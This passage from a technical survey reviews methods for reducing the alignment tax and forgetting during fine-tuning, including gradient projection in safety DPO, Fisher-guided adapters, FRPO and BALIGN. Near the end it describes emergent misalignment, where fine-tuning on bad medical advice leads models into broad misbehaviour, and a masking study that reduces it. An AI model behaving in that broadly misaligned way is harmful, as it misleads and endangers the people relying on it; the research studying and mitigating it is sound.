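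With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary update changes the parameters by $(-0.02,0.04)$. To first order, it lowers the safety loss by 0.20 but raises the reference loss by 0.10. The projected update, $(-0.032,0.024)$, lowers the safety loss by 0.16 and leaves the reference loss unchanged, also to first order. The rule removes the component along the reference gradient even when the two gradients point in similar directions, so it can discard a change that would have lowered both losses.

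The table shows average raw scores for DPO on safety data, over four safety tests and six general ones. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 general examples.

| Model | Training | Safety | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DPO | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 72.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO with general data | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO with projection | 73.8 | 49.2 |
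| Qwen2.5-7B | Before DPO | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with general data | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with projection | 78.9 | 56.5 |

Projection prevented nearly all of Llama's average loss in skills and kept the gain in safety. General data protected skills about as well, but safety was lower. Projection helped less when SFT came before DPO. Llama's general score was then 47.9 with projection and 43.1 without it, and safety was almost equal.

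Some losses don't show up in the averages. Llama's score on the stereotyping test, one of the four safety tests, fell from 89.9 to 70.3 with ordinary DPO and to 75.9 with projection.

The method protects mainly what the reference sets cover. Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy after DPO was 1.94% with only the helpfulness set, 3.17% with only the truthfulness set and 3.35% with both. The gradients also go out of date. When they weren't refreshed, accuracy was 1.50%, no better than with ordinary DPO. The choice of directions matters in general, since misalignment barely fell when Nadaf projected gradients away from a persona subspace.

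Projection doesn't depend on which tokens annotators judged. If an update makes "I hope this helps" more common without affecting the reference losses, projection doesn't remove that change. A trainer could add a reference set of answers that end once they have given the requested fact, but would first have to know that the model adds the phrase.

### Fisher-guided adapters

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of keeping a model's refusals intact when someone later fine-tunes it. The paper uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns an addition $\Delta W=AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices.

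Their method uses Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity described earlier, in the form of a matrix $F$. It takes the most sensitive directions, splits $\Delta W$ into the part along them and the rest, and penalizes the two parts separately. Another penalty discourages overlap between them. The penalty on the sensitive part is proportional to

$$\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\|^2$$

where $\Delta W_A$ is that part, so a change of a given size costs more in a more sensitive direction.

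The researchers report that the method reduced the loss of safe behaviour by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new tasks. They say they evaluated only one model, a version of Llama 3.

Another problem is that the published definition of $F$ uses the loss on the new task, so its most sensitive directions are those that matter most to that task and may have little to do with refusals. To check this, the researchers tested changes along these directions and found that even small ones did considerable harm to refusals. A Fisher matrix computed from safety data would be more direct, but it might still not be enough. In the toy task from *RL's Razor*, a Fisher-weighted measure based on the old task explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

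### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network's weights, while SFT changes most of them. This difference might explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced the pattern in their own runs to rounding.

They had trained in bfloat16, a number format that stores only about two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 rounds away and leaves the weight unchanged. When they retrained in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. In all the methods they compared, the weight changes also had full rank, so the changes weren't confined to a few directions.

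Reinforcement learning may still make smaller changes than SFT. But the number of unchanged weights depends partly on the numerical format used to store them, and it doesn't show that the model has kept its earlier behaviour.

### Preparing for later fine-tuning

Skills and safe behaviour also have to survive whatever training comes next. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the earlier stage so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a given KL divergence of the current one. Leaving out the usual KL penalty, this is equivalent to maximizing

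$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the model's worst responses. Suppose one model always scores 0.7, while another scores 1 in 75% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.75, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the formula gives 0.70 for the first and 0.27 for the second. A small shift towards the bad answers would lower the second model's average, so FRPO favours the first.

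The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO, and both versions reached 73.0% on MATH-500. They then fine-tuned both on code. The GRPO model fell to 42.3% in mathematics, while the FRPO model fell only to 64.5%. Their scores on a programming test were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%. This FRPO model used the best of seven values of $\lambda$, but all seven did better than GRPO.

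In a second experiment, models trained for safety with FRPO kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions. FRPO did not clearly reduce the alignment tax of the safety training itself. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, safety training lowered the IFEval score from 39.6 to 34.4 with GRPO and to 36.6 with FRPO, while programming scores rose slightly with both.

### Choosing preference pairs

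Kim and colleagues leave DPO unchanged and select the pairs it trains on. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three properties.

- The reference margin is the difference between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses under the reference model. A large positive margin means that the model already prefers the chosen response, so there is little to learn. A large negative one means that training has to overturn a strong preference.
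- The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one.
- Word similarity measures how closely the vocabulary of a pair resembles that of general tasks.

The length difference matters because DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the chosen Eiffel Tower answer has 14 tokens and the rejected one, which lacks the closing phrase, has 9. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.1, the difference that DPO rewards grows by $1.4-0.9=0.5$, although the model is no better at telling a right date from a wrong one.

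The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human preferences about harmlessness. The gain below is the increase in the share of new pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Loss of general skills (points) | Gain in preference accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 |

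Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since training on a random 5% of the pairs limited forgetting nearly as well as BALIGN did. BALIGN's selection mainly improved what the model learned from the same number of pairs. That gain is in how well the model ranks existing responses, which may not match the quality of the answers it writes.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the amount of data constant by splitting the pairs into five equal groups according to each property and training a separate model on each group. When they grouped pairs by reference margin, the model trained on the lowest-risk group lost 0.08 points in general skills, and the model trained on the highest-risk group lost 3.48. When they grouped pairs by length difference, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19. Word similarity had little effect on forgetting, but training on the most similar pairs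 improved preference accuracy much less.

The length result fits the idea that unjudged tokens contribute to the alignment tax, because pairs that differ greatly in length probably contain more text that didn't affect the judgement. But such pairs may also differ in topic or quality, and the researchers didn't mark which tokens annotators had judged.

### How much of the tax comes from unjudged tokens?

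None of these experiments measures how much of the alignment tax comes from unjudged tokens, and published experiments that do are hard to find. Measuring it would require marking which spans were judged, doing two training runs that differ only in whether the loss includes the unjudged tokens, and testing general skills after both.

On-policy training with a correctness check often caused almost no total loss of skills, so any net contribution from unjudged tokens must have been small too. DPO on safety data caused a much larger loss in Llama. Projection prevented nearly all of that loss at equal average safety, so a real conflict between safety and other skills can explain little of it. The rest could come from drift on unjudged tokens, from the way DPO changed the judged tokens, or from a change of style that lowered scores without reducing skill.

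Token masking comes closest to separating these. Liu and colleagues' masks prevented more than half of the loss in general accuracy after DPO, but the masks selected tokens by their estimated effect on skills, regardless of whether anyone had judged those tokens. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that training on only a few key tokens or parameters would avoid the alignment tax, but it doesn't measure how much of the tax the other tokens cause.

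*TAME* (2026) applied a more suitable design to emergent misalignment. It identified the tokens in bad medical advice that contributed most to the broad misbehaviour, removed them from the SFT loss, and compared the result with a random mask. For Llama, many of these tokens expressed more certainty than the advice deserved. Masking them reduced emergent misalignment by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen. The model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was 3.7 times as high as with the random mask on the targeted style of wording, but only 1.3 times as high on medical content.

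The random mask is essential because training on fewer tokens can reduce forgetting by itself, as Kim and colleagues found with training on fewer pairs. Suppose DPO lowers a model's general accuracy by 4 points, and masking the unjudged tokens reduces that drop to 1 point. If masking the same number of random tokens reduces it to 1.5 points, only half a point of the 3-point improvement comes from masking the unjudged tokens in particular.
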